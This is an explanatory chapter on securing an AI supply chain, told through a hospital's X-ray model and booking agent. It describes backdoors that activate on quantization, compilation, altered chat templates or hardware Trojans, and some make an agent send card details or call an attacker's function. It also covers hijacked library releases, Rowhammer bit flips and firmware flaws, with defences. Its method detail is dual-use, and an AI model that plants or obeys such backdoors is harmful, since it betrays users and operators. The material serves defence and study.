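The new model needs more memory than the hospital's server has, so the technician compresses it. The usual method, quantization, rounds each weight so that it takes up less space. A model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The rounding changes nearly every weight slightly, and a model that nobody has tampered with normally works almost as well afterwards.

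Compressing a model rounds many different weights to the same value, which an attacker can exploit. If the compressed format allows only 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on, every weight between 0.1 and 0.3 becomes 0.2. Moving a weight from 0.12 to 0.28 then changes the full-size model but not the compressed one.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*, were the first to turn this into an attack on large language models. It has three steps:

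1. Fine-tune a model to misbehave, both at full size and when compressed.
2. For each weight, calculate the range of values that would round to the same compressed value.
3. Train the full-size model to behave well again, moving any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest edge.

The compression methods they attacked divide the weights into blocks and scale each block by the size of its largest weight, *s*. If *a*, *b* and *c* are neighbouring values in the compressed format, a weight *w* rounds to *b* when:

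*s*(*a* + *b*)/2 < *w* < *s*(*b* + *c*)/2

The team kept the largest weight in each block fixed so that *s* would not change. The finished model therefore still compresses to exactly the same misbehaving model as it did before step 3, however well it behaves at full size.

In the clearest result, a 3-billion-weight coding model wrote code without security flaws 70.5% of the time before the attack. After the attack but before compression, it did so 82.6% of the time, so a customer comparing the two versions would have preferred the attacked one. After compression by each of three common methods, the attacked model wrote secure code only 2.8%, 5.6% and 7.2% of the time. Its score on a standard programming test stayed within a point of the original model's. Compression alone brings out the behaviour, so the attack needs no trigger in the input. The security tests covered only four kinds of flaw,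 and the largest model tested had 7 billion weights.

Adding a little random noise to the weights before compression can undo the attack by pushing many of them out of their ranges. In one model, the right amount of noise raised the share of secure code after compression from 18.5% to 97.5%. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%, and ten times as much ruined the model's programming ability. Egashira and colleagues warn that noise could have side effects that benchmarks do not measure. They also recommend a simpler measure, testing the compressed model.

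#### Later attacks on agents and adapters

*Mind the Gap* (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, a popular single-file format for compressed models. Song and colleagues changed the training to widen the gap between good and bad answers. Their compressed models inserted an advertisement in up to 92.4% of tests.

Agents are harder to attack this way because they have to issue commands in an exact format. When *AGENTQ* (Liu and Yan, 2026) applied the earlier method to agents, the compressed models could no longer produce valid commands, so nobody would have deployed them. Editing only the earlier layers of the network solved this. With the best compression method for each model and task, the attack then worked on 76% to 100% of triggered inputs, and it never worked at full size. In one demonstration, Liu and Yan ran the same 9-billion-weight file at two compression settings and changed nothing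 else. The model behaved properly at 16 bits and carried out the attacker's command in every trial at 4 bits.

An attacker may not need to supply the model. In *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter to respond to the small differences that compression makes to a model, without changing the model itself. One of their adapters chose which function a program should call, much as the hospital's agent chooses between booking and cancelling. On the targeted requests, it chose the attacker's function 88% to 97.6% of the time when the model was compressed to 4 bits, and never when the model was uncompressed. Across all three tasks in the study, the attack succeeded in 47.67% to 100% of cases. Success fell to as low as 24.67% when the victim's compression settings differed from those used in training, and the attack mostly failed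 at 8 bits.

Li and colleagues propose running the same test cases with and without compression and counting, for each type of request, how many go from right to wrong. Suppose the hospital has 400 test requests, 40 of them cancellations, and 12 of the cancellations go from right to wrong under compression. Overall accuracy falls by only three percentage points, which might look like a normal effect of compression, but 30% of cancellations now fail. The hospital should repeat the test whenever the technician changes the compression settings.

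### Models that change when someone compiles them

A machine-learning compiler turns a model into a program that runs quickly on a particular processor. To save time, it merges and reorders calculations. Computers round after each step, so the order can slightly change the result. If a computer kept only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 twice would leave 1,000, while adding the two 4s first and then the 1,000 would give 1,010.

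Real compilers change a model's output only slightly. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared image classifiers before and after compilation and found that the outputs differed by less than one in a million. In each comparison, the classifier gave the same answer before and after compilation for all 100 randomly chosen images.

Chen and colleagues then built models in which such a difference would matter. They split each model in two near the beginning and designed a trigger that produced unusually strong signals in the first part. They looked for a threshold that those signals would cross in the compiled model but just miss in the original. Finally, they trained the second part to give the attacker's answer whenever a signal crossed the threshold. They used official, unmodified compilers.

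The team tested six image models with three compilers on two kinds of processor. Before compilation, the trigger did no better than chance, and four backdoor detectors rated the models much like clean ones. After compilation, the trigger worked 96.6% to 100% of the time (rounded to 100% in the paper's abstract). The original and compiled models agreed on more than 99.9% of ordinary images, so a routine comparison would have found almost no difference. Fine-tuning on clean data reduced the trigger's success rate to between 5% and 24% in three models, still above chance.

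These classifiers are closer to the hospital's X-ray model than to its appointment agent. The attack also worked on two small text classifiers, but the team did not try it on models that write text. Some versions of the attack worked with several compilers, while one worked 99.8% of the time on its target set-up and no better than chance on five others. A clean test on the maintenance firm's computer may therefore be no evidence that the model is safe on the hospital's. The engineer has to test the compiled model on the type of server the hospital uses, and even that test can miss the attack, because an ordinary test set will not contain the trigger.

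Chen and colleagues also reported "natural triggers" in 31 of 100 popular models that nobody had attacked. This is weaker evidence of danger because they searched for images on which a model's two highest scores were almost tied, so the slightest difference could change the answer, and because the resulting triggers covered large parts of the image.

### Chat templates and preprocessing

A chat template is a small program that arranges a conversation into the format a language model was trained on. It marks which words came from the user and which from the system's owner, and it runs on every request. GGUF files include the template alongside the weights, so anyone who repackages a model can change it.

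In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to the chat templates of 18 models. When the user's message contained a chosen everyday phrase, the new lines inserted a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers. Average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy stayed within about two percentage points of normal. The team also altered a shopping agent's template so that the agent would send the customer's card details to an outside address at checkout. The agent did this in all four trials and completed each purchase normally.

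*BadTemplate* (2026) describes the same route. Defences that look for suspicious text in users' messages or web pages miss the hidden instruction because the template adds it afterwards, in the place reserved for the owner's instructions. Hugging Face's security scans passed the altered files that Fogel and colleagues uploaded, because the scans look for dangerous code and these templates contained only ordinary template commands. Templates have also carried dangerous code. In May 2024, developers of a popular program for running GGUF models fixed a flaw that let a template run any code on the computer, but the fix does not stop hidden instructions.

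Templates are at least easy to read. The engineer can extract the template from the downloaded file and compare it line by line with the one the original developer published. On a public site, an automatic comparison would raise constant false alarms because many organisations customise their templates. A hospital with one agent can avoid these by approving its own version and rejecting any other.

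The X-ray model has no chat template, but a program crops each image and adjusts its brightness before the model receives it. Someone could edit that program to darken images from one scanner until a collapsed lung is hard to detect. The engineer can check for this by keeping a few hundred original X-rays, including some from every scanner, and sending them through the whole running system after each update. Testing the model on already-cropped images would miss the tampering because it skips that program.

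### Hostile releases of honest libraries

The technician installs the libraries last. If an intruder has broken into a library project's accounts or the automated system that builds its releases, a new release can contain code that the developers never wrote. That code then runs on every computer that installs the update.

#### Ultralytics, December 2024

In December 2024, an attacker put cryptocurrency-mining software into four releases of Ultralytics, a widely used image-recognition library with almost 60 million downloads. According to PyPI (2024), the main public store of Python libraries, the first tampered releases came through the project's genuine build process. The attacker had planted code in a cache of files that the build process reuses, so reading the library's source code would not have revealed it.

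Ultralytics then published a release to fix the problem, but Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* reports that this release was compromised too. Users who updated promptly installed the mining software again. Two days later, the attacker published two more releases directly to PyPI.

#### LiteLLM and Mercor, March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that passes requests between a company's programs and many language models. The hospital might use it to connect the booking software to its agent. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two tampered releases that stole passwords and access keys. The code could also spread through Kubernetes clusters, groups of servers that run software together, according to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). FutureSearch's staff, who were the first to report the attack to PyPI, found it by luck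 when a mistake in the hostile code made it copy itself until their computer crashed.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the intrusion to Trivy, a security scanner that the project ran while building its releases. Customers who used LiteLLM's official ready-made server package were unaffected because it specified exact library versions and did not fetch the new ones. LiteLLM later checked its previous 20 versions and found no sign of tampering.

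Accounts disagree about how long the releases were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* says that PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. Three hours is more credible, because the security firm Integrity360 also gives 13:38 and puts the discovery at 11:48, after the 40 minutes would have ended.

| Tampered release | Published (UTC) | Time available |
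|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41 | 4 December 2024, 20:51 | About 12 hours |
| Ultralytics 8.3.42 | 5 December 2024, 12:47 | 1 hour |
| Ultralytics 8.3.45 | 7 December 2024, 01:41 | About 8 hours |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 | 24 March 2026, 10:39 | About 3 hours |

The Ultralytics times come from Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

The attack took only a few hours to reach Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed a breach that may have exposed company and user data. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that Meta suspended its work with Mercor, that OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, and that a class action followed on behalf of more than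 40,000 people. Hackers later shared internal messages and videos from Mercor. The company disputes the claims in lawsuits over its handling of data. None of these accounts describes anyone altering the training data that Mercor supplied.

#### Miasma, June 2026

Miasma is a worm, a hostile program that spreads by itself. According to The Next Web's *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack*, it runs when a developer downloads an infected code repository and opens it in an AI coding agent. It steals the developer's passwords for cloud services and code sites, then uses them to copy itself into every repository the developer can edit.

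On 5 June 2026, the code-hosting site GitHub, which Microsoft owns, disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories after detecting signs of the worm. They belonged to four Microsoft organisations on the site, and one contained material on fine-tuning language models. Disabling them all took 105 seconds and broke the automated builds of projects that depended on them (Jones, 2026, *GitHub nukes 70+ Microsoft repos, breaks CI/CD pipelines, following suspected worm infections*). The 105 seconds do not include the time the worm had already been in the repositories. Microsoft restored the repositories after a review.

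The attacker apparently got in with credentials that were stolen in May and never replaced, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026). Microsoft had studied the worm, Miasma, only days before. Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) reports that the company's researchers found it had infected more than 90 versions of Red Hat's packages, which carried genuine digital signatures.

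### From stolen passwords to an altered model

The Ultralytics attacker wanted computing power, and the LiteLLM and Miasma attackers wanted passwords. These incidents show that outsiders can run code inside organisations that build and use AI, but there is no public evidence that any of the attackers changed how a model behaved.

An intruder with the right password could take the next step fairly easily. With the maintenance firm's password for the hospital's file server, the intruder could edit the agent's weights directly. A password for the firm's code repository would give access to the retraining script, the chat template and the program that crops the X-rays. At a data supplier like Mercor, an intruder with a stolen account that can edit labels could poison the next training set. Miasma already uses stolen passwords to change other people's code.

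The hospital can make this harder by giving the server that runs the agent read-only access to the model files. If anyone steals a password, the hospital should replace every password that the affected computer held, including those for automated tasks. It should then compare the weights, templates, scripts and settings with the approved copies, because investigators who look only for copied patient records could miss an altered model.

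### Whether to install updates at once or wait

Security staff usually want updates installed quickly. Once developers publish a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw and attack anyone who has not updated. But an immediate update can bring in a tampered release before anyone has noticed the tampering. All four releases in the table were gone within 13 hours, so a hospital that waited a week before installing each new release would have avoided them.

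The risk of waiting to install updates depends on how many of them fix dangerous security holes. Suppose one in 1,000 library releases is malicious, and other people discover 90% of these within a week. Suppose also that six of the hospital's 60 library updates over five years fix a hole that attackers could use against its server.

| Policy | Chance of installing a hostile release in five years | Extra days with a dangerous hole open |
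|---|---|---|
| Install everything at once | 5.8% | 0 |
| Wait a week for everything | 0.6% | 42 |
| Wait a week, except for the six urgent fixes | 1.1% | 0 |

Delaying every update lowers the chance of installing a hostile release by 5.2 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack through an unpatched flaw is below about 0.13% a day, or one in 800. A server that anyone on the internet can reach may well face a higher risk than that, while one that only hospital staff can reach may not. These figures are invented, but exempting urgent fixes from the delay keeps most of the benefit whenever few updates are urgent.

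Attackers can exploit the exception by presenting a malicious release as an urgent fix, and the second Ultralytics release shows that they can also tamper with a genuine attempt at a fix. The hospital should therefore make an exception only when someone other than the library's developers has confirmed the security hole. The technician can first run the fix for a few hours on a test server that holds no real passwords, watching for unexpected network connections or heavy processor use. Sometimes the hospital can instead switch off the vulnerable feature until the week is over.

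A delay works only if the technician's tools apply it to every library they install. Installing one library often brings in dozens of others, and the tools may fetch the newest version of each. The hospital can prevent this by listing the exact version and hash of every library. LiteLLM's ready-made package fixed its versions in this way. Someone then has to keep the list up to date, or the delay becomes permanent and old security holes stay open.

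Waiting also works only if other people find the problem. If everyone waited a week, fewer users would be running new releases, although security companies would still scan them. The LiteLLM code might have gone undetected much longer if it had not crashed a computer. A week's delay offers even less protection against a tampered template or a model that misbehaves only when compressed, since either can behave normally until it receives a particular input.

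## Replacement parts, firmware and repairs

The hospital can compare a model file or a template with its approved copy, but it has no similar way to check a chip. When an accelerator card in one of its X-ray servers fails, a repair technician fits a replacement, and a hospital engineer checks the serial number on the label against the invoice. By then, several companies have usually handled the card, and some could have changed what it does.

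### An accelerator card from factory to resale

| Stage | Who handles the card | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Design and manufacture | Chip designers, firms that license parts of the design, the chip factory, the board assembler | Add a hidden circuit, or copy the secret key that identifies the card |
| Distribution | Distributors, resellers, delivery drivers | Substitute a counterfeit or used card, or load different firmware |
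| Installation | The repair technician | Fit another card, or switch off a protection such as memory error correction |
| Firmware update | The card and server makers, and anyone who can log in to the server's management controller | Install altered firmware |
| Repair depot | Depot staff and their subcontractors | Replace chips, load firmware, or send back a different card |
| Resale | Brokers and refurbishers | Sell a worn or altered card as new |

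Few people can change the circuits inside a chip, because the change has to happen before or during manufacture, but many more can swap or open a finished product. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical attack on an industrial site in which the attackers regularly pay a delivery driver to take two-hour lunch breaks. When the driver is carrying a shipment of computers to the site, the attackers use the break to open the van, hide a small wireless computer in the new equipment and repack the boxes.

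Most counterfeiters relabel used or cheaper parts as new ones to make money, and have no interest in the customer's model. In 2024 a US court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment, some of which went to hospitals and the military. A counterfeit part can still unintentionally weaken a system, because its firmware has an unknown origin and it may lack the maker's security features.

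Sending equipment to a repair depot calls for more caution than having it repaired on site, because the hospital can supervise a technician in its own server room but not in a workshop in another city. A substituted card may also be able to change data outside its own memory. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) points out that some devices can read and write a server's main memory without going through its processor, so a malicious one could overwrite any weights stored there. Many servers can restrict each device to its own area of memory, and the hospital should check that this protection is on.

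### Firmware and management controllers

Altering firmware can take no more than a login and a file. According to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026), nearly every business server contains a baseboard management controller, a small computer with its own firmware, operating system and network address. Administrators use the controller to restart or reinstall a server from another building, and an intruder can do the same. Hostile controller firmware stays in place even when a hospital wipes the server's disks and reinstalls everything.

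In June 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2025) added a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC, software for server management controllers, to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active attacks. It was the first management-controller flaw in the catalogue, according to *A Historic First* by Eclypsium, the security firm that found it. The flaw could let an attacker skip the login, take control of the server and modify its firmware. SecurityWeek's *CISA Warns AMI BMC Vulnerability Exploited in the Wild* lists HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo among the affected makers. CISA's notice does not name the attackers or their victims, so it does not show whether any of the attacked servers ran a machine-learning model.

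Digital signatures are supposed to keep altered firmware out, but the program that checks them can have flaws. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) describes a year of failed repairs to this check in Supermicro's controllers. After a flaw became public in January 2025, researchers at Ivanov's company, Binarly, bypassed Supermicro's fix and then its next fix. One bypass worked even with the board's hardware protection for firmware turned on. In January 2026, Supermicro released patches that Binarly could not defeat. The bypasses were carried out in a laboratory, and the official record of one of the flaws, MITRE's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* (2025), gives CISA's assessment of its exploitation as "none".

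A server with one of these flaws might accept altered firmware from a repair technician's memory stick, a route that the hospital had ruled out in its table of entry points. The hospital should add the controller's firmware version to that row of the table and review the row whenever the maker announces a flaw.

The hospital will have to update its server firmware often, because new flaws keep being found. In August 2026 the security company runZero disclosed more than a dozen in controllers from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. Its scans found about 86,000 controllers exposed to the internet, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. The following month, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026) presented runZero's findings on OpenBMC, an open-source controller system, including ways around its login. In October, *Critical UEFI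 Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reported that an exploit aimed at servers was circulating for a flaw in UEFI, the firmware that starts a computer. The hospital can greatly reduce its exposure by putting its controllers on a separate network that only named administrators can reach.

### How one flipped bit can ruin a network

An error in memory can change a running model while the model file on disk stays the same. Computers often store a weight in 16 bits: one for the sign (*s*), five for the exponent (*e*) and ten for the fraction (*m*). The weight's value is:

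(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024)

A weight of 0.046875, for example, is 1.5 × 2^(−5). Its exponent, *e*, is 10, or 01010 in binary, and *m* is 512. If the leftmost exponent bit flips from 0 to 1, *e* becomes 11010, which is 26. The weight is then 1.5 × 2^11, or 3,072, which is 65,536 times larger than before.

Suppose a neuron multiplies three inputs, 1, 2 and 1, by the weights 0.046875, −0.02 and 0.03, and adds the results. Its output is normally about 0.037. After the flip, it is about 3,072, and the other two inputs no longer practically affect the result. The next layer combines this number, which is more than 80,000 times too large, with ordinary ones and passes the error on, so the network's final answer may have little to do with the picture.

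Flipping a bit in the fraction has a much smaller effect. Flipping the seventh fraction bit from the right would raise the same weight from 0.046875 to 0.048828 and the neuron's output from about 0.037 to 0.039.

Which weights have their signs reversed matters more than how many. Galil and colleagues found that reversing the signs of up to 100,000 randomly chosen weights did not consistently reduce the accuracy of many image networks. When they chose the weights carefully, reversing two signs cut the accuracy of one common image network by 99.8%. In a 30-billion-weight language model, reversing two carefully chosen signs lowered the score on a reasoning test from 78% to 0%.

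Random errors can occasionally do serious damage too. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped about three in every 10,000 bits of a small language model's weights. The model's text was badly degraded in 26 of 500 trials and close to normal in most. An owner who sees a sudden collapse in a model's output should therefore consider a hardware fault as well as an attack.

### Inducing errors in graphics memory

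Memory chips store bits as electrical charges in rows of cells. Reading one row repeatedly can make charge leak from neighbouring rows until some of their bits flip. Researchers had studied this effect, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory for a decade before Lin, Qu and Saileshwar produced it in the memory of a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000 (*GPUHammer*, 2025). Graphics cards are the most common accelerators for machine learning.

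The team found eight bits that they could flip and tested four of them on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. They made 50 attempts per model, moving the weights each time so that the flip hit a different weight. The table gives the worst result for one exponent bit and one fraction bit.

| Model | Normal accuracy | After an exponent flip | After a fraction flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.64% |
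| VGG16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.20% |
| ResNet50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.84% |

The exponent flip cut the accuracy of all five models to roughly that of random guessing among 1,000 kinds of object. Eight attempts were usually enough. The attacker needed only an ordinary user's permission to run programs on the card. However, the attacker and victim had to share the card, as customers of some cloud services do, and its error correction had to be off. The team found no flips on two other Nvidia products, the A100 and the RTX 3080.

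Error correction stores extra bits that let the card correct one flipped bit and detect two. It slowed machine-learning programs on the A6000 by 3% to 10%, and many systems run without it. A technician could switch it off during a repair and give speed as the reason, so the hospital should check the setting after every visit.

Later work has weakened this defence. Error correction still stopped three attacks that followed GPUHammer and used flipped bits to take control of the whole computer, but in *GPUThor*, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) found a way to hammer memory much harder. On four Nvidia cards of one generation, they produced 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte with error correction off, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one crashed the card. They also took control of the host computer, after searching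 for suitable bits for four days and then attacking for under two minutes. They did not alter a model in this experiment, but someone with that much control could.

The newer attack produced no bit flips on the newer graphics cards the team tested, or on cards with HBM, the memory in most large data-centre accelerators. Administrators can watch for a sudden rise in corrected errors, although the card's counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors.

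Nvidia accepts a card for replacement once errors have used up the spare rows in part of its memory, and GPUThor brought the A6000 to that point within 18 hours. The researchers warn that owners could claim free replacements this way. A dishonest contractor could do the same to make a healthy card look broken, then send it to a depot of the contractor's choosing.

### Hidden circuits

A hardware Trojan is a circuit that someone adds to a chip to make it misbehave under chosen conditions. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) described the threat to neural-network chips. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a Trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx. An accelerator usually can't hold a whole model at once, so the server sends it the weights in portions. The added circuit detected particular weights as they arrived and replaced 30 of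 them, 0.069% of the total. A traffic-sign model then classified stop signs as right-of-way signs when a trigger covered 6.25% of the picture.

The Trojan made the circuit 0.24% larger and did not slow the model. It changed the weights only inside the accelerator, so the model file's hash would still match.

A chip designer rarely knows which model a customer will run years later, so Warnecke and colleagues designed the Trojan to be manufactured without replacement weights. The attacker later obtains a copy of the model, works out which weights to replace and loads the replacements through an update or during a workshop visit. This requires access to both the chip's production and the finished system, which the team considered realistic for governments and multinational companies.

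An attacker can tamper with some accelerators without access to the factory. A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the owner can rewrite by loading a file, so an update can contain a Trojan. In *FINN-Tro*, Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut (2026) altered the software that converts a trained network into such a file. They did not need access to the training data, and they left the trained weights unchanged. Their circuit counted the inputs and, from the fifth onwards, forced the network towards one answer. On a real board, accuracy fell from 92.96% to 10.12% for handwritten digits and from 84.19% to 10.00% for small photographs.

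The conversion software's own test missed the Trojan because it ran one input and then reset the counter. The hospital would quickly notice a collapse like this, but an attacker could choose a milder effect and a later start. If the Trojan activated only after 10,000 X-rays, the hospital's 2,000-image acceptance test would end before it activated.

A supplier who prepares both the model and the chip can divide a backdoor between them. *HAMLOCK* (2025) did this for image classifiers, and *How to Backdoor LLMs via Hardware Model Co-Attack?* (Amgain, Paria and colleagues, 2026) extended it to language models. The edited model produces a recognisable pattern of internal activity when its input contains the trigger. The altered chip detects the pattern and sends back a signal that switches on behaviour stored in the weights. On trusted hardware the model behaves normally. In the strongest result,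 the model refused to answer 99.5% of prompts containing the trigger. The team did not test whether physical measurements of the chip, such as its power use, would reveal the Trojan.

All of these are laboratory demonstrations by people who controlled the design. They show that a Trojan could work, but there seems to be no confirmed public case of one in a commercial AI accelerator.

### The Bloomberg and Nvidia disputes

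In October 2018, Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese operatives had put spy chips on Supermicro server boards, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Supermicro, Amazon and Apple denied it. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt Amazon's and Apple's denials. An outside firm hired by Supermicro found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published another article in 2021, but nobody has produced one of the boards for independent examination.

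In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an accelerator Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited US calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The regulator does not seem to have published technical evidence, and a proposal to require tracking in future chips does not show that existing ones contain a hidden function.

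Neither claim should count as a known attack. But a buyer can't disprove them by testing a few chips, since a hidden function might never appear in the tests. The hospital can still make substitution harder and check as much of a card as possible.

### Buying, recording and inspecting parts

Buying directly from the maker or an authorised distributor means that fewer unknown parties handle a part during distribution. It offers little protection against tampering at the factory or by a delivery driver. When a card is scarce and the repair firm offers one from a broker, the hospital could run the X-ray model on its standby server until an authorised part arrives.

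Hardware provenance depends on a chain-of-custody record, which names everyone who has held the card and gives the date, serial number and tamper-evident seal number at each handover. The hospital should read the card's electronic identity as well as its label, and record it again when the card comes back from a depot. If the depot returns a different card without giving notice of the exchange, the hospital should reject it. The record shows who had an opportunity to tamper, but its reliability depends on the people who made the entries.

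Large buyers can inspect a sample. Suppose 10 cards in a delivery of 1,000 are counterfeit and inspectors always recognise a fake. A random sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one, and the buyer would need to inspect about 260 for a 95% chance. If an attacker has altered only the one card meant for a particular server, a sample of 50 has a 5% chance of including it. Sampling is therefore better at detecting a bad batch than at detecting a targeted attack. The hospital, with three replacement cards in five years, should inspect every one.

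Photographing and weighing a part can expose a crude substitute, but not a few extra transistors. *Security for Machine Learning-based Systems* (Khalid, Hanif and colleagues, 2018) suggests looking for Trojans by monitoring a chip in use, measuring physical signs such as its power consumption, and formally verifying its design. Warnecke and colleagues object that these methods need a chip or design known to be clean for comparison, which a customer doesn't have if the designer is the attacker. The customer would then have to reverse-engineer the circuit.

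Running the same X-rays on a different make of accelerator is more practical for the hospital. If the two cards give clearly different scores for an image, an engineer can investigate. This would catch a Trojan that was active during the comparison, but not one that had not yet been triggered.

### Signed firmware, verified boot and attestation

With verified boot, a small program that the manufacturer permanently stored in the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware before running it. That firmware checks the next piece, and so on up to the operating system. If a repair depot has altered any piece without the signing key, the device refuses to start or reports the failure.

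The chain of signature checks protects against outsiders only while the key stays secret and each check works. It also has to reject old firmware, because a version with a known flaw still carries a valid signature. Ivanov found that Supermicro's final patches blocked old versions without changing the company's signing keys, which he recommended replacing.

Verified boot runs inside the device, so its owner may not see the result. Hardware attestation lets the owner check from another computer:

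1. The hospital's computer sends the card a new random number.
2. The card combines the number with hashes of the firmware and settings it started with.
3. It signs the result with a secret key that the maker installed.
4. The hospital's computer checks the signature against the maker's certificate, and the hashes against approved values.

The random number prevents someone from replaying an old response. If the checks pass, the hospital knows that a report of approved firmware has just been signed with a genuine card's key. The checks would expose a counterfeit that lacks a valid key, and would expose altered firmware if nobody has tampered with the component that measures it. The hospital must also compare the card's identity with its purchase records, because an altered server could forward the request to a genuine card elsewhere.

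Attestation does not show that the approved firmware is free of flaws. Its hashes cover what the card loaded, so they don't reveal a hidden circuit, and the card in Warnecke and colleagues' attack could produce a report that shows no problem. The hashes also don't reveal bits that flip after the measurement. The report covers the model only if the system measures the weights too.

A dishonest maker could keep a copy of the key it installs, and an attacker with physical access may be able to extract one. In October 2025, an attack called TEE.fail used a device placed between a server's processor and its memory, at a cost of under $1,000, to recover secret attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with such a key can forge a clean report. Smith and Ingram describe a related weakness: the link between a server and its graphics card is unencrypted, so an attacker with physical access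 can copy an entire model from it. A repair depot has the access and time for such attacks, so the hospital should combine attestation with seals and custody records.

### When hardware tampering is worth the effort

Spirito and colleagues sort attackers by resources. Those who use published tools or write simple ones may spend up to about $10,000. Teams that can find new flaws spend up to about $10 million. Sophisticated supply-chain attacks appear only in the highest class, where budgets start at about $1 million. Mada's backdoored adapters cost about $30 each in computing time. That figure excludes the attacker's labour and access, but the difference is still significant.

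A maintenance contractor who can already overwrite the hospital's model has little reason to build a Trojan chip, because changing a threshold or a few hundred labels would be cheaper and easier to pass off as a mistake. Inducing memory errors makes more sense for an outsider who shares a rented GPU and cannot edit the model file.

Attackers have more reason to alter hardware when the owner checks data and software carefully, when the change has to survive retraining and reinstallation, or when the same part goes to thousands of customers. Altering hardware also suits an attacker who already works in the right place, such as a chip design company or a depot. A military system can meet several of these conditions, but a single hospital probably meets none.

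Management controllers are easier to tamper with than hardware, because an attacker with ordinary software skills can exploit a published flaw and gain nearly as much control as from a hardware change. The hospital ranked its entry points without considering how much skill and money each attack requires. In a ranking that includes these, the accelerator card should drop below the labels and software libraries, while firmware stays at the top. The hospital should therefore isolate and patch its controllers before it pays anyone to examine a chip.

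## Checking an update before it is installed

The maintenance firm has sent the hospital a new X-ray model after its quarterly retraining. Before installing it, a hospital engineer needs to know whether this is the file the firm approved and whether that file is harmless. Cryptography can show that nobody has altered the file since the firm signed it, but not that it was harmless when signed, because that depends on how the model will answer inputs that nobody has tried. An engineer who takes a valid signature as proof that the model is harmless may install a backdoored one.

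### Is this the file the supplier approved?

| Check | What it proves | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one from which someone computed the recorded hash | Tampering before that moment, or an intruder who can edit the record |
| Digital signature | Someone with the supplier's key approved the file | A stolen key or a dishonest signer |
| Model signature | Someone with the key approved every file in the model's download | A backdoor already in the model |
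| Build attestation | A named build system made the file from named source files | Hostile source files, or a hijacked build system |
| AI bill of materials | The supplier declared these parts | Undeclared parts, and tampering inside a declared part |
| Reproducible build | Two parties made identical files from the same inputs | Hostile inputs |

#### Hashes and signatures

SHA-256, the usual hashing method, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and nobody knows how to make a second file that gives the same number. Hashes are especially useful for checking parts that should stay the same. Of the hospital's 93 changes in five years, only the 20 retrainings should have altered the X-ray model's weights. After each of the other 73, the engineer can recompute the model's hash within minutes. If the hash has changed, someone did more than the job required.

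The hospital needs a trustworthy record to compare the update with, because an intruder who replaces a file on a supplier's download page can usually replace the hash beside it as well. Public sites such as PyPI and Hugging Face publish hashes, but a matching hash shows only that the download is the same as what someone uploaded.

Fixing the hash of an approved version also protects a customer from later changes by the publisher. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes a campaign that hid a Windows remote-control program at the end of model files. The attacker later changed the chat template so the model would print the command that unpacks the program. A customer who had fixed the hash of the first version would have avoided the new template but would still have had the hidden program. A GGUF file lists the size of each table of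 weights, so a checking program can calculate where the file should end and reject anything after that point.

To sign a file, a supplier computes the file's hash and combines it with a secret key. Only someone with the secret key can produce the resulting signature, which anyone with the matching public key can check. Some signing services also enter every signature in a public log that is very hard to alter unnoticed. A supplier that watches the log can spot a signature it did not make, which may be the first evidence that someone has stolen its key.

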